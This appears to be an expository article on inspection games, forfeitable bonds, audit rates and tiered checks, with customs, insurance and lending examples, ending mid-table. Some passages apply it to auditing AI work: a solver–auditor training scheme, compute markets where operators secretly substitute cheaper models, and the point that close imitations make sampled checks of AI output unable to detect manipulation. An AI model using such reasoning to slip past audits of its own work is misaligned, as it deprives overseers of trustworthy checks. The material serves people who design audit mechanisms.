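# Inspection games with tiered checks and forfeitable bonds

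## The inspection game and the parts of the mechanism

An inspection game is a mathematical model of two parties whose interests conflict. One party is required to follow a rule but could gain by breaking it. The other wants the rule kept but has the resources to check only part of the time. Researchers have applied such models to arms control, tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security, as von Stengel (2016) notes in *Recursive Inspection Games*.

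A more elaborate version of the basic game adds tiered checks and a bond. The inspector runs a cheap test on every report, then an expensive test on some of them. The inspected party deposits money in advance and loses it if the inspector finds a falsehood. The main question is how much a lie can be worth before this arrangement stops deterring it.

### One customs declaration, step by step

Suppose an importer brings in a container of leather shoes and owes €30,000 in duty. On plastic shoes the duty would be only €10,000, so a false declaration that nobody catches saves €20,000. The importer is the *agent*, the party who submits a report and could gain by manipulating it. The customs office is the *checker*, which decides whether to check and bears the cost of checking. Events run in this order:

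1. The importer lodges a *bond* (B) of €50,000 with the customs office. Even an importer who never loses a cent of it pays something for this, because the money could have earned interest elsewhere. That is the *capital cost* (κ), counted per euro of bond and per declaration.
2. The importer files the declaration, which is the *report*. The importer knows what is in the container and the office does not. *Manipulation* means any deliberate falsification for gain, whether of the declaration itself or of the evidence about it, such as the invoice.
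3. The office scans the documents and compares the declared goods with the invoice and the shipping weight. This *cheap check* costs little (c1, say €10) and goes wrong in both directions. It flags a manipulated report with probability f and an honest one with probability h.
4. The office either escalates the case or releases the goods. A flagged declaration goes on to the costly test with probability e1, an unflagged one with probability e0. The office chooses these *escalation probabilities*. If it sets e0 to zero, an importer whose papers get past the scan has nothing more to fear.
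5. For an escalated case, officers open the container. This *full verification* costs far more (c2, say €1,000) and is still imperfect. It detects manipulation with probability d and wrongly condemns an honest report with probability w, for instance when an officer mistakes real leather for plastic.
6. On a finding of manipulation, the office keeps the bond and collects the proper duty. Otherwise the importer gets the bond back, or leaves it in place for the next shipment.

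Most of this mechanism affects the importer through two probabilities. The *catch probability* (p) is the overall chance that the office detects a manipulated report, and the *wrongful forfeiture probability* (q) is the overall chance that an honest importer loses the bond. Simpler models have no cheap check, so the office has no grounds for treating declarations differently and opens some share of all containers, called the *audit rate* (a).

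The word "stake" can be confusing. The *gain at stake* (G) is what a successful manipulation is worth to the agent, here €20,000, and "high stakes" means that G is large. In blockchain papers, "stake" means the bond posted in advance, and "slashing" means its loss. Raising the stake in that sense strengthens the deterrent rather than the temptation, which grows with G.

The two parties' interests conflict, but not quite symmetrically. The importer wants low duty, quick release and the bond back. The office wants the right duty, but also wants to avoid spending €1,000 to inspect a container of honestly declared shoes. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wishes above all to deter violations and, where deterrence fails, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Likewise, the ideal scheme in *Inspection games in arms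 control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) induces legal behaviour. A customs office that succeeds by this standard finds nothing wrong in the containers it opens, so its inspections look wasteful to an accountant.

### Expected payoffs, mixed strategies and commitment

A player's *expected payoff* is the average result of a choice, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose the catch probability is 25 per cent. A lying importer then has a 75 per cent chance of saving €20,000 and a 25 per cent chance of losing the €50,000 bond, for an average gain of €2,500 per false declaration. At a catch probability of 30 per cent, the same lie loses €1,000 on average. An honest importer who faces no risk of wrongful forfeiture averages zero in both cases, leaving aside the capital cost, which honest and dishonest importers both pay. The increase of five percentage points therefore makes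 honesty the better choice. Rearranging the same calculation gives the *safe stake threshold* (G*), the largest gain at stake at which honesty is still the agent's best choice.

This arithmetic assumes the importer is *risk-neutral*, caring only about the average payoff. Someone whose business would collapse without the €50,000 might stay honest at 25 per cent, while a gambler might lie even at 30 per cent.

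A *strategy* is a plan for what to do in each situation that can arise, and a *mixed strategy* leaves some of the choice to chance, with set probabilities. Officers at the port need chance because importers can exploit a fixed pattern. If officers open every tenth container in order of arrival, an importer who can count will time the false declaration to arrive ninth. If they open each container with a probability of one in ten, inspections cost the same on average, but the importer can't predict which containers they will open.

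An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The simplest inspection game has no equilibrium in which both sides act predictably. If importers were always honest, the office would save money by not opening containers. But if it never opened them, importers would lie, and the office would start opening containers again. The equilibrium is therefore mixed, and importers sometimes lie.

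The outcome changes if the checker has *commitment*, meaning that it can bind itself in advance to a checking rule and follow the rule even when a given check is not worthwhile. An office with commitment announces that it will open three containers in ten and then does so, even if it expects to find only the declared shoes. Game theorists call this "inspector leadership", and in von Stengel's model it leads the other side to act legally for as long as inspections remain. Whether a real office has commitment depends on its budget, legal duties and oversight.

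### Where the parts come from

The oldest work in this theory dates from the Cold War. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as goods from an assembly line under a treaty limiting military production, or tremors under a nuclear test ban. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call Dresher's model probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Dresher also worried that the other side may tamper with the collection from which the inspector draws the sample.

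Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell Dresher's game with a customs inspector and a smuggler. There are n nights, and the inspector can patrol on k of them. The smuggler may attempt one crossing, knows k and learns of each patrol as it happens. The smallest interesting case has two nights and one patrol. The inspector scores 1 if the patrol catches the smuggler, 0 if the smuggler gets across, and one half if the smuggler never tries. If the smuggler can predict the night of the patrol, he can cross safely on the other night. The inspector's best plan is to patrol on the first night with probability one third. If the smuggler crosses that night, the inspector scores one third on average. The average is the same if the smuggler waits, because there is a two-thirds chance that the patrol is still available on the second night, in which case he stays at home and the inspector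 scores one half. Otherwise he crosses freely and the inspector scores 0. Knowing the plan doesn't help the smuggler as long as the nightly draw stays secret.

Dresher's game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. This describes a treaty poorly, since both sides may be worse off after a detected violation than under compliance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped the assumption and introduced commitment. The inspector may announce a mixed strategy in advance, while the other player has already promised to comply and so can hardly threaten to break that promise. The inspector can therefore commit first. The same is true in customs, where the office can publish its inspection rate but an importer cannot announce how often it will lie. Maschler (1967), in *The inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*,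 then examined how the game depends on a system of detectors.

Avenhaus and Krieger date the introduction of statistics to about 1968, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons required inspectors to account for nuclear material using instruments that measure imperfectly. *Inspection games*, the 2002 survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, accordingly treats inspection as a statistical test whose data the inspected party can manipulate. The inspector starts from the hypothesis that the other side behaved legally and uses the evidence to decide whether to reject it. Rejecting the hypothesis when it is true is a false alarm, which h and w measure for the two customs checks. Accepting it when it is false is a missed violation, which happens with probability 1 − f at the document scan and 1 − d at the opened container. For a given test, making one error less likely makes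 the other more likely. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that as the false-alarm probability goes to zero, the probability of missing a violation in general goes to one.

An inspection game differs from ordinary testing because the inspected party chooses what to submit. A factory that samples light bulbs for defects has no opponent, whereas an importer with something to hide picks the false declaration that the scan is least likely to flag. The relevant values of f and d are therefore those for manipulation by someone who has studied the checks, and a trial run on ordinary clerical errors will probably overstate them.

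Penalties are the subject of a separate line of work in economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, holds that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With Y for the proceeds of the offence, F for the punishment in money terms, p for the probability of conviction and U for the offender's utility, the expected utility is

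EU = p·U(Y − F) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) trace the framework to Bentham in 1789. They credit Becker with the first formal statement of the enforcement problem and with treating the probability of detection as something the state chooses. Catching people is expensive. Becker cites an estimate that public spending on police and courts in the United States in 1965 was about $500 for each reported major felony. If offenders are risk-neutral, the state can cut the probability of conviction, raise the fine in proportion and get the same deterrence for less money. In the customs case, this means opening fewer containers and asking for a larger bond.

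In Becker's formula, the offender keeps the proceeds Y even after conviction and pays F, whereas in the customs example an importer who is caught must also pay the proper duty and so loses the gain. With €20,000 to gain and €50,000 to lose, lying stops being profitable when the probability of being caught reaches 40 per cent on Becker's convention and about 29 per cent on the customs one. Which convention fits depends on whether the checker catches the lie in time to undo it.

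A fine also has to be collected, which is why Polinsky and Shavell cap it at the offender's wealth. A bond removes this difficulty because the checker already holds the money. The proposal goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), who were concerned with bribery. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, they considered either rewarding enforcers or requiring them to post bonds. In their version, the customs officer posts the bond, not the importer. Eric Rasmusen classes their paper among the "bonding models" of wages, in which an employer pays so well that the prospect of losing the job keeps the worker honest. The same logic applies if the importer posts the bond instead, but the officer then has no bond to forfeit.

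The remaining part, a report that the checker must pay to verify, comes from Townsend (1979), *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. Townsend wanted to explain why so many loans promise a fixed repayment when a share of the borrower's profits would spread the risk better. In the model, only the borrower sees how a project turned out, unless the parties pay for verification, which reveals the truth without error. Before the outcome is known, they sign a contract that sets what the borrower will pay and in which cases verification will take place. Where there is no verification, the payment must be a flat sum, because a borrower who could pay less by reporting a worse result would do so. Where there is verification, the payment and the verification cost together must be less than the flat sum, or the borrower would have no reason to request it. The best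 contract of this kind verifies only poor results, which makes it much like an ordinary loan with bankruptcy as the audit. Townsend then shows that verifying at random can improve on this contract, making one party better off and neither worse off.

The customs mechanism is harder to analyse than Townsend's because it includes a bond and its checks can err. Townsend, Becker and Maschler all assume that checks happen as planned. Townsend's parties sign a contract that specifies when to verify, Becker's state picks a probability of conviction, and Maschler's inspector announces a strategy. Dresher's inspector cannot commit to a plan in this way and, like any other player, chooses what to do each night.

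*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a method for training language models, and it sides with Dresher on that question. It starts from Becker's model of the offender and from Becker and Stigler's point that enforcers need incentives too. One model, the solver, produces an answer, and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to escalate it to a more extensive procedure that uses more resources. The deterrent is a penalty in training rather than a bond. The auditor is also trained, with a reward for each error it catches and a deduction for each audit, and nothing commits it to a fixed rate of checking. A heavier penalty on the solver can therefore partly backfire, because the auditor has less to gain from looking for errors as they become rarer.

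## The largest gain the mechanism can protect

The safe stake threshold comes from comparing the average payoffs of an honest agent and a manipulating one. Suppose the agent is risk-neutral and the checker commits to a checking policy, so the agent can take the catch probability p and the wrongful forfeiture probability q as given. An honest agent loses the bond B with probability q, so its average payoff is −qB. A manipulating agent's average payoff depends on how much of the gain it keeps if caught.

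In the customs example, detection cancels the gain. A false declaration then earns G with probability 1 − p and loses B with probability p. Honesty is at least as good when

(1 − p)G − pB ≤ −qB

and solving for G gives the threshold

G* = (p − q)B / (1 − p).

In Becker's version the offender keeps the proceeds whatever happens. The condition becomes G − pB ≤ −qB, and the threshold is

G* = (p − q)B.

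The capital cost appears in neither formula and only affects whether anyone is willing to post the bond. The formulas hold whatever checks produce p and q, though these take some work to derive when there are two tiers. If full verification is the only test, p = ad and q = aw.

Recent papers on paying strangers to run AI models use both formulas. The operator of such a service can cheat by running a smaller, cheaper model than the customer paid for, and a checker can discover this by running the job again. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) gives the standard condition for a single job, which is that the expected penalty must be at least the computing cost that cheating saves. This is the second formula, because the operator keeps the saving even if caught. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes one such service, uses the first formula,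 counting the gain only if nobody challenges the result. The second seems safer here, because an operator who is caught has still saved the electricity.

*EigenAI* also argues that cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability", because verification costs little compared with the gains from fraud. Low verification costs make frequent challenges affordable, but the paper's inequality holds only if the probability of a successful challenge exceeds G/(G + B), where G is the gain from cheating and B is the bond. This threshold is 9 per cent when the bond is ten times the gain and 50 per cent when the two are equal.

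### What bonds and audits contribute

Take a bond of 1,000, a detection probability of 0.9 and no wrongful forfeiture. The thresholds are then as follows.

| Audit rate (a) | Catch probability (p) | Threshold if detection cancels the gain | Threshold if the agent keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 99 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 220 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 818 | 450 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 2,571 | 720 |
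| 1.0 | 0.90 | 9,000 | 900 |

Both thresholds are proportional to the bond, so a bond of 2,000 would double every figure in the last two columns. If the agent keeps the gain even when detected, each extra percentage point in the audit rate adds 9 to the threshold. If detection cancels the gain, more audits make the agent both more likely to lose the bond and less likely to collect the gain, so the threshold rises faster than the audit rate. Doubling the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the threshold by 2.2, and doubling it from 0.5 to 1 multiplies it by 11.

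The choice of formula matters much more at high audit rates than at low ones. Once the catch probability is above one half, a bond smaller than the gain can deter an agent who must give the gain back if caught, but it never deters an agent who keeps the gain, even if the checker verifies every report.

A designer often knows the gain at stake and wants the smallest sufficient bond. If detection cancels the gain, that is

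B = (1 − p)G / (p − q)

and if the agent keeps it, B = G / (p − q). For a fixed bond, the smallest sufficient audit rate is

a = G / (dG + (d − w)B)

in the first case and a = G / ((d − w)B) in the second. An answer above 1 means that no audit rate is enough. To protect a gain of 500 with a bond of 1,000, the checker must verify 37 per cent of reports if detection cancels the gain and 56 per cent if it doesn't. At an audit rate of 0.2, the bond would have to be about 2,280 or 2,780.

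Real enforcement can differ greatly from these figures. Polinsky and Shavell report that American tax authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns in 1995 and that the civil penalty was ordinarily 20 per cent of the underpaid tax. Even if every audit uncovered every lie, the formula would require a penalty of about 58 times the unpaid tax.

In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) build a market on the trade-off between bonds and audits. Owners of idle graphics cards run AI models for strangers, and their pay stays locked for seven days. A worker caught cheating in an audit loses all the locked pay, along with any bond posted on joining. Busier workers have more pay locked up, so the market can audit a smaller share of their jobs. The minimum is about one job in 1,260 at 200 jobs a day and about one in 126,000 at 20,000 jobs a day, which in both cases is roughly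 one audit a week for each worker.

Wrongful forfeiture lowers the threshold only slightly. It does so because an agent who may lose the bond even when honest has less to lose by lying. Suppose full verification condemns one honest report in a hundred, so w = 0.01. At an audit rate of 0.2, the threshold drops from about 220 to 217, or from 180 to 178 if the agent keeps the gain. The drop is small because the bond's deterrent effect depends on the difference between d and w, which falls only from 0.90 to 0.89. Polinsky and Shavell find the same for fines, where acquitting the guilty and convicting the innocent both weaken deterrence.

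The same error can still drive honest agents away. If the agent keeps the gain and the bond is just large enough to deter cheating, an honest agent loses an average of G × w/(d − w) per report, which here is 1.1 per cent of the gain at stake. Fewer audits with a larger bond, or more audits with a smaller one, leave that loss unchanged. Lin and Zhang reach a similar conclusion about their market, assuming that cheating saves as much as the job pays, that audits detect 90 per cent of cheating, and that honest workers will accept losing at most 1 per cent of their income to false findings. Under these assumptions, no audit rate can both deter cheating and keep honest workers if the error rate is above 0.9 per cent.

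### One bond behind many reports

So far each report has had its own bond. Suppose instead that an agent submits ten reports at once against a single bond of 1,000, with a catch probability of 0.18 for each. The agent loses the bond once, however many lies the checker finds, and detection cancels only the gains on the reports where it happens. If the findings are independent of each other, lying on all n reports doesn't pay when

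n(1 − p)G ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]B.

For one report this gives a threshold of 220, as before, and for ten it gives about 105 per report. Ten lies bring ten times the expected gain of one, but the chance of losing the bond rises only from 18 to 86 per cent. The first finding takes the whole bond, so the other nine lies carry no further penalty.

A designer who applies the formula to each report separately will therefore overestimate what the bond protects. The limit has to apply to the total gain at stake under one bond at any moment. In this example, a total of 220 is always safe, however the agent divides it among reports. If the findings are independent, the bond can protect a total of 1,052 across ten equal reports, and at most B/(1 − p), about 1,220, across any number of equal reports. But the findings may not be independent. If the same trick fools the checker on either all ten reports or none,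 the threshold per report is only 22.

The checker can restore the threshold per report to 220 by reopening old reports, if catching one lie exposes every other lie and cancels all the gains. Each additional lie then puts the gains from the others at risk, so the agent's best deviation is a single lie.

Delay creates the same problem in Lin and Zhang's market. Their proof considers jobs one at a time and assumes that a worker cannot cheat after an audit has caught it. A worker who handles 2,000 jobs a day has seven days' pay, for 14,000 jobs, locked up. At twice the minimum audit rate, which the paper uses as a safety margin, the worker completes an average of 7,000 dishonest jobs before an audit detects one. If the verdict takes three and a half days to arrive, the worker can complete 7,000 more. The savings from cheating then equal the forfeited pay, ignoring any loss of future work, and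 a longer delay makes cheating profitable. The paper requires only that verdicts arrive within the seven days, which allows delays long enough for this worker to profit.

Shang and colleagues identify a related weakness in systems that take only a fraction of the bond for each finding. The bond shrinks with every penalty while the saving from the next dishonest job stays the same, so a condition that holds at the start can fail later. Taking the whole bond at the first finding prevents this.

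Blockchain systems face a version of the problem in which the reports belong to different customers. In "restaking", an owner pledges money that already backs one service to others as well. In *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026) consider one unit of capital backing three commitments. Total exposure is one unit if the owner divides the capital among them, but three units if all of it backs each commitment, in which case three simultaneous failures create claims for three units when only one is available. EigenLayer, a restaking system, now offers a "Unique Stake" design in which only one service can take any given part of the bond. The paper models designs between these extremes by capping total exposure at a multiple of capital.

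For deterrence alone, one shared bond is better than separate bonds. Ten separate bonds of 100 would protect a gain of only 22 per report, while one shared bond of 1,000 would protect 105 if findings are independent. But sharing works only if everyone counts the total exposure, and it does not help customers who expect compensation from the bond. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues in which failures often had a common cause, relaxing the cap multiplied rewards by 2.47 and the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases by 3.77.

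### Many kinds of manipulation

An agent can usually lie in more than one way, and the lies differ in value and in how easily a check finds them. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, deals with this in a study of networks that pay individuals to provide services such as data storage or wireless coverage. For a manipulation m, let Gₘ be the gain and pₘ the chance of failing the check when the agent uses the best available disguise. An honest agent fails with probability q. The *deterrence ratio* is the largest value of

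Gₘ / (pₘ − q)

over every profitable manipulation and every situation in which the agent might be. When the agent keeps the gain and submits only one report, honesty is best if the bond is at least this large. The situations matter because an agent who is honest on average may still cheat on a day when honest work is unusually expensive. Qazi's full model adds the threat of a lower reputation, which can replace part of the bond.

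A less valuable lie can require a larger bond if inspection is less likely to expose it. Suppose a customs office opens 20 per cent of containers and wrongly condemns 1 per cent of the honest ones it opens, so that q = 0.002. Declaring leather shoes as plastic gains €20,000, and opening the container reveals the lie 90 per cent of the time. The required bond is 20,000/(0.18 − 0.002), or about €112,000. A forged certificate of origin gains €4,000, but opening the container reveals it only 5 per cent of the time, so the required bond is 4,000/(0.01 − 0.002), or €500,000.

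If the office sets the bond too low to deter some manipulations, taking the whole bond for every lie gives an importer who is going to lie anyway no reason to prefer a small lie. Polinsky and Shavell discuss this as "marginal deterrence". It is a reason to make penalties rise with the harm, but a lower penalty for small lies may encourage people to tell them.

The deterrence ratio grows without limit as pₘ approaches q. When the two are equal, or a manipulated report is less likely to fail than an honest one, no bond is large enough. Qazi states this as an impossibility result for mechanisms that see only a pass or a fail. The proof is short. Let L be everything the agent loses by failing instead of passing, which is never negative. Honesty then beats manipulation by

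(pₘ − q)L − Gₘ.

If pₘ = q, the first term is zero and honesty earns Gₘ less than manipulation for any L. If pₘ is below q, the first term is negative, and raising L widens the gap. Suppose honest agents fail 1 per cent of the time, and manipulators who tailor their evidence to the test fail 0.5 per cent of the time. On top of its gain, manipulation then saves an average of 5 in forfeited bonds if the bond is 1,000, and 5,000 if it is a million. Cancelling the gain on detection still leaves honesty worse off, as long as some manipulated reports pass.

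Qazi notes that better evidence, either from a check with more than two outcomes or from verification outside the mechanism, might still deter such a manipulation. How serious the problem is depends on the work. Cryptographic proofs that a provider is storing a file leave little room for deception, so modest bonds are enough. Checks on samples of computing work, including the output of AI models, are much weaker, because a good enough imitation brings pₘ down towards q. Auditing more often doesn't help against a perfect imitation, since it raises both probabilities in the same proportion.

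A very large bond can also distort honest behaviour. Suppose an importer could pay €200 for a surveyor's report that reduces the chance of wrongful forfeiture by one in a thousand. If the bond is above €200,000, the importer gains by buying the report, even if it is useless to everyone else. Qazi assumes away such precautions and notes that without this assumption the penalty has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

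### Displacement between channels

If a checker concentrates on one kind of manipulation, agents may switch to another. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) analyses this problem for a lender who uses a formula to score loan applicants. An applicant who falls short can earn a credential honestly, inflate an income figure or invent assets. The lender chooses how often to verify each item. The paper calls each item that an applicant could fake a *channel*.

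In their example, the applicant gets 1 for being accepted, 0 for being rejected and −1 for being caught. Earning the credential reduces this payoff by 0.6, faking income by 0.3 and faking assets by 0.2. Getting caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than succeeding, so faking also reduces the expected payoff by twice the probability of detection. If that probability is 5 per cent for both fakes, the total reduction is 0.4 for income and 0.3 for assets, so the applicant fakes assets. At 40 per cent, the reductions are 1.1 and 1.0, both more than the credential's 0.6, so the applicant earns the credential.

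If the lender raises the detection probability for assets to 40 per cent and leaves income at 5 per cent, faking assets costs 1.0, but faking income still costs 0.4, which is less than the honest route. The applicant switches to faking income, so the extra checks prevent no fakes. To make honesty the cheapest choice, the lender needs a detection probability of at least 20 per cent for assets and 15 per cent for income. Because both conditions must hold, checks on one channel are worth more when the other is also covered.

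This makes it difficult to divide a limited number of inspections among many channels. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the problem is NP-hard when different agents can use different, overlapping sets of channels, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. If the lender has no fixed limit and pays for each inspection, an efficient method exists, at least when the goal is to stop people from faking rather than catch them.

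In the model, the applicant falsifies only one item at a time because the chance of detection depends on which item is false, not on how false it is. If larger lies are easier to detect, an applicant may do better by exaggerating several items slightly. A checker who has tested only for large, isolated lies would then overestimate the chance of detection.

### Risk aversion and mistaken beliefs

A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to losing the bond, so the same arrangement protects a larger gain. Suppose an agent has total wealth of 2,000, half of it in the bond, and values every doubling of wealth equally. If the catch probability is 0.18, the bond is never wrongly forfeited, and detection cancels the gain, then the threshold is about 329, compared with 220 for a risk-neutral agent.

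Relying on the extra margin would be unwise, since a checker rarely knows how risk-averse an agent is. Risk aversion also makes wrongful forfeiture worse for honest agents. Polinsky and Shavell point out that honest people often far outnumber offenders, so sparing them this risk can justify a much smaller penalty.

Agents also differ in what they lose when a checker catches them. An established importer may lose customers along with the bond, while a company set up for a single shipment may lose little beyond the bond. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform audit rate deters only those with the most to lose. If audits are costly, the checker's best rate may be one that leaves the other agents undeterred, so some continued manipulation does not prove that the audits have failed.

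Agents decide whether to lie based on how likely they think they are to be caught. If the checker verifies 20 per cent of reports but agents think it verifies 10 per cent, the effective threshold is 99 instead of 220. Agents with gains between those two figures will lie and, on average, lose money. A checker that publishes its audit rate and keeps to it can correct this mistake.

It is less clear whether secrecy could help the checker. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that concealed audits deter no more than announced ones, but they assume that agents never overestimate a concealed audit rate. Polinsky and Shavell mention authorities that withhold the rate in the hope that people will overestimate it. If people do, secrecy can raise the threshold until they learn how rarely the checker looks.

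## The cheap check and the rule for escalation

The threshold formulas take the catch probability as given. With two tiers of checking, it depends on how well the cheap check separates manipulated reports from honest ones, and on how the checker uses the result. A manipulated report can reach full verification by two routes. Either the cheap check flags it, with probability f, and the checker escalates it with probability e1, or the cheap check misses it and the checker escalates it anyway, with probability e0. Full verification then detects the manipulation with probability d, so

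p = d[f·e1 + (1 − f)·e0].

An honest report reaches full verification with probability

h·e1 + (1 − h)·e0.

Multiplying this probability by w gives q, the probability of wrongful forfeiture. Multiplying the same probability by c2 and adding c1 gives the average cost of checking an honest report. This cost matters most because nearly all reports are honest when deterrence works.

Suppose the cheap check costs 1 and flags 60 per cent of manipulated reports and 5 per cent of honest ones. Full verification costs 50, detects 90 per cent of manipulation and wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest reports. The checker escalates half of the flagged reports and 2 per cent of the others. A manipulated report then has a 30.8 per cent chance of full verification, so the probability of catching it is about 0.277. An honest report has a 4.4 per cent chance, so checking it costs 1 + 50 × 0.044 = 3.2 on average.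 With a bond of 1,000, the safe stake threshold is about 383 if detection cancels the gain and 277 if the agent keeps it.

To reach the same catch probability without the cheap check, the checker would have to verify 30.8 per cent of all reports, at a cost of 15.4 each. To see where the saving comes from, write D for the chance that a manipulated report reaches full verification. The chance for an honest report is then

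(h/f)·D + (1 − h/f)·e0.

In the example, h/f is one twelfth, so a checker who escalates only flagged reports verifies an honest report one twelfth as often as a manipulated one. The second term is the extra cost of verifying unflagged reports.

### The red flags theorem

The checker in the example could spend its money better if f really is fixed at 0.6. Raising e1 by one percentage point makes verification 0.6 points more likely for a manipulated report and 0.05 points more likely for an honest one, a ratio of 12 to 1. Raising e0 by one point adds 0.4 points for a manipulated report and 0.95 for an honest one, a ratio of 0.42 to 1. If the checker escalates only flagged reports, it can escalate 88 per cent of them at the same cost of 3.2 per honest report. This raises the catch probability to 0.475 and the threshold from 383 to 905.

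In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) prove a general version of this for insurance claims. In their model, some policyholders who have had no accident file a claim anyway, and they differ in how much the dishonesty troubles them. The insurer sees which warning signs each file contains and decides whether to send the claim to a special unit, which always discovers the truth but costs money. Each combination of signs has a *likelihood ratio*, its probability in a fraudulent claim divided by its probability in an honest one. The insurer wants to minimise what it spends on investigations plus what it pays out on undetected fraud.

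The best rule ranks the combinations by likelihood ratio and sets a cutoff. The insurer investigates every claim above the cutoff and none below it, and has a reason to randomise only at the cutoff. If it instead investigated some claims with a low ratio while paying others with a higher ratio unexamined, it could shift investigations from the first group to the second and catch fraud just as often while investigating fewer honest claimants. The same argument underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the best test of a hypothesis.

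Random audits can be cheaper than predictable ones, a result that goes back to Townsend. An insurer that investigated every claim, for example, could skip a few at random and still deter fraud. This seems to conflict with using a fixed rule of this kind, yet insurers in practice tend to investigate certain claims as a matter of course and pay the rest. Dionne and colleagues point out that a claimant cannot fully control which signs a file will show, so the outcome is still uncertain under a fixed rule. Someone who knows the rule exactly, and knows that a false claim has a two-thirds chance of showing enough signs, faces the same gamble as if the insurer drew lots.

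A single yes-or-no flag does little to reduce the need for random selection. In the example, the cutoff falls on the flagged reports, so the checker escalates a random 88 per cent of them. With many signs of different strength, each combination covers few reports, so the checker has almost nothing left to randomise. The theorem also holds if claimants don't know the investigation rate and guess it from cases they have heard about, because more investigations still lead to less fraud.

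The signs in this model cost nothing because they are already in the file. When the cheap check costs money, the randomness should go in a different place. *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad* (Menichini and Simmons, 2008) studies an investor who funds a project and, as in Townsend's model, must pay to learn how it turned out. Before the outcome is known, the investor can buy a public signal about it, such as a credit rating. If the signal is worth buying, and the project would be profitable whatever the signal showed, the investor should buy the signal either always or with some fixed probability. The investor should then follow a fixed rule, auditing every report of a poor result after a good signal and none after a bad one. The investor pays for the signal whatever the entrepreneur later reports, but pays for an audit only after a poor report, so it is better to economise on the signal than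 on audits.

In the running example, suppose the checker wants a catch probability of 0.277 and escalates only flagged reports. Running the cheap check on every report and verifying 51 per cent of the flagged ones costs 2.28 per honest report. Running the cheap check on a random 51 per cent of reports and verifying every flag costs 1.80. The first method costs more because the checker pays to check every report but ignores 49 per cent of the flags. If the cheap check were free, both methods would cost 1.28. Menichini and Simmons likewise find that random audits can be just as good when the signal is free.

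Running the cheap check on only a sample of reports matters most when audits are rare. If the checker needs to verify fewer than about 2.2 per cent of reports, as in Lin and Zhang's market for computing work, running the cheap check on every report costs more than it saves. Sampling avoids this loss.

### What the theorem saves an insurer

Dionne and colleagues fitted their model to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. They compared 857 files that claims handlers had referred to the company's investigators with about 1,000 files that had aroused no suspicion. The investigators had established or suspected fraud in 673 of the referred files. Thirteen warning signs predicted fraud. An alert from an expert and falsified documents or duplicated bills were among the strongest. Pressing for a quick settlement had about half the weight of falsified documents, and filing late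 had little weight.

Thirteen yes-or-no signs can form 8,192 combinations. Dionne and colleagues ranked them all and looked for the cheapest cutoff, using the company's average claim of €1,284, a cost of €280 per investigation and an estimate that 8 per cent of claims were fraudulent. The best cutoff was the 194th combination, which is 3.2 times as likely in a fraudulent claim as in an honest one. This rule sends 67 per cent of fraudulent claims and 4 per cent of honest ones to investigators, who examine 9.2 per cent of all files and find fraud in 58 per cent of those.

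Under this rule, fraud and investigations together cost €13.21 per policyholder per year. Investigating every claim would cost €61.60, far more than the €22.60 it would cost to investigate none. Over about 500,000 claims, the rule saves €21 million, or 41 per cent of what the company would otherwise lose to fraud.

These figures leave out deterrence, because the main calibration assumes that people file as many false claims as before. A claim at the cutoff has about a 22 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and 22 per cent of €1,284 is roughly the €280 cost of an investigation, so investigating it breaks even. If investigations also discourage fraud, the insurer should investigate more claims, including some on which it expects to lose money, which only a checker that can commit to its policy in advance will do.

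The best cutoff also depends on who is claiming. Dionne and colleagues show that the insurer should investigate more readily in groups where fraud is more common and more easily deterred by the risk of detection. Policyholders with only third-party insurance had an estimated fraud rate of 10 per cent, and under the rule the insurer investigates 15.8 per cent of their claims. For a lower-risk group with an estimated rate of 5.8 per cent, it investigates 6.4 per cent.

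The 67 per cent figure may be too optimistic. The fraudulent files came from claims that handlers had already found suspicious, so they probably show more warning signs than fraud that nobody noticed. The calibration also assumes that investigators never make mistakes and treats suspected fraud as proven.

### Agents who avoid the flags

Under the theorem's rule, the checker ignores reports below the cutoff, which is dangerous if some agents can deliberately stay below it. If the checker in the running example keeps e1 at one half and lowers e0 from 2 per cent to zero, the cost per honest report falls from 3.2 to about 2.3. The threshold against an ordinary manipulator falls only slightly, from 383 to 370. But an agent who never triggers a flag is now completely safe, whereas at e0 = 0.02 the threshold against him was about 18.

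The table compares three rules that each cost 3.2 per honest report. It gives the threshold for agents whose manipulated reports trigger the cheap check at different rates, assuming the bond is 1,000 and detection cancels the gain.

| Rule | Flag rate 60% | Flag rate 5% | Flag rate 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap check; verify 6.4% of reports | 60 | 60 | 60 |
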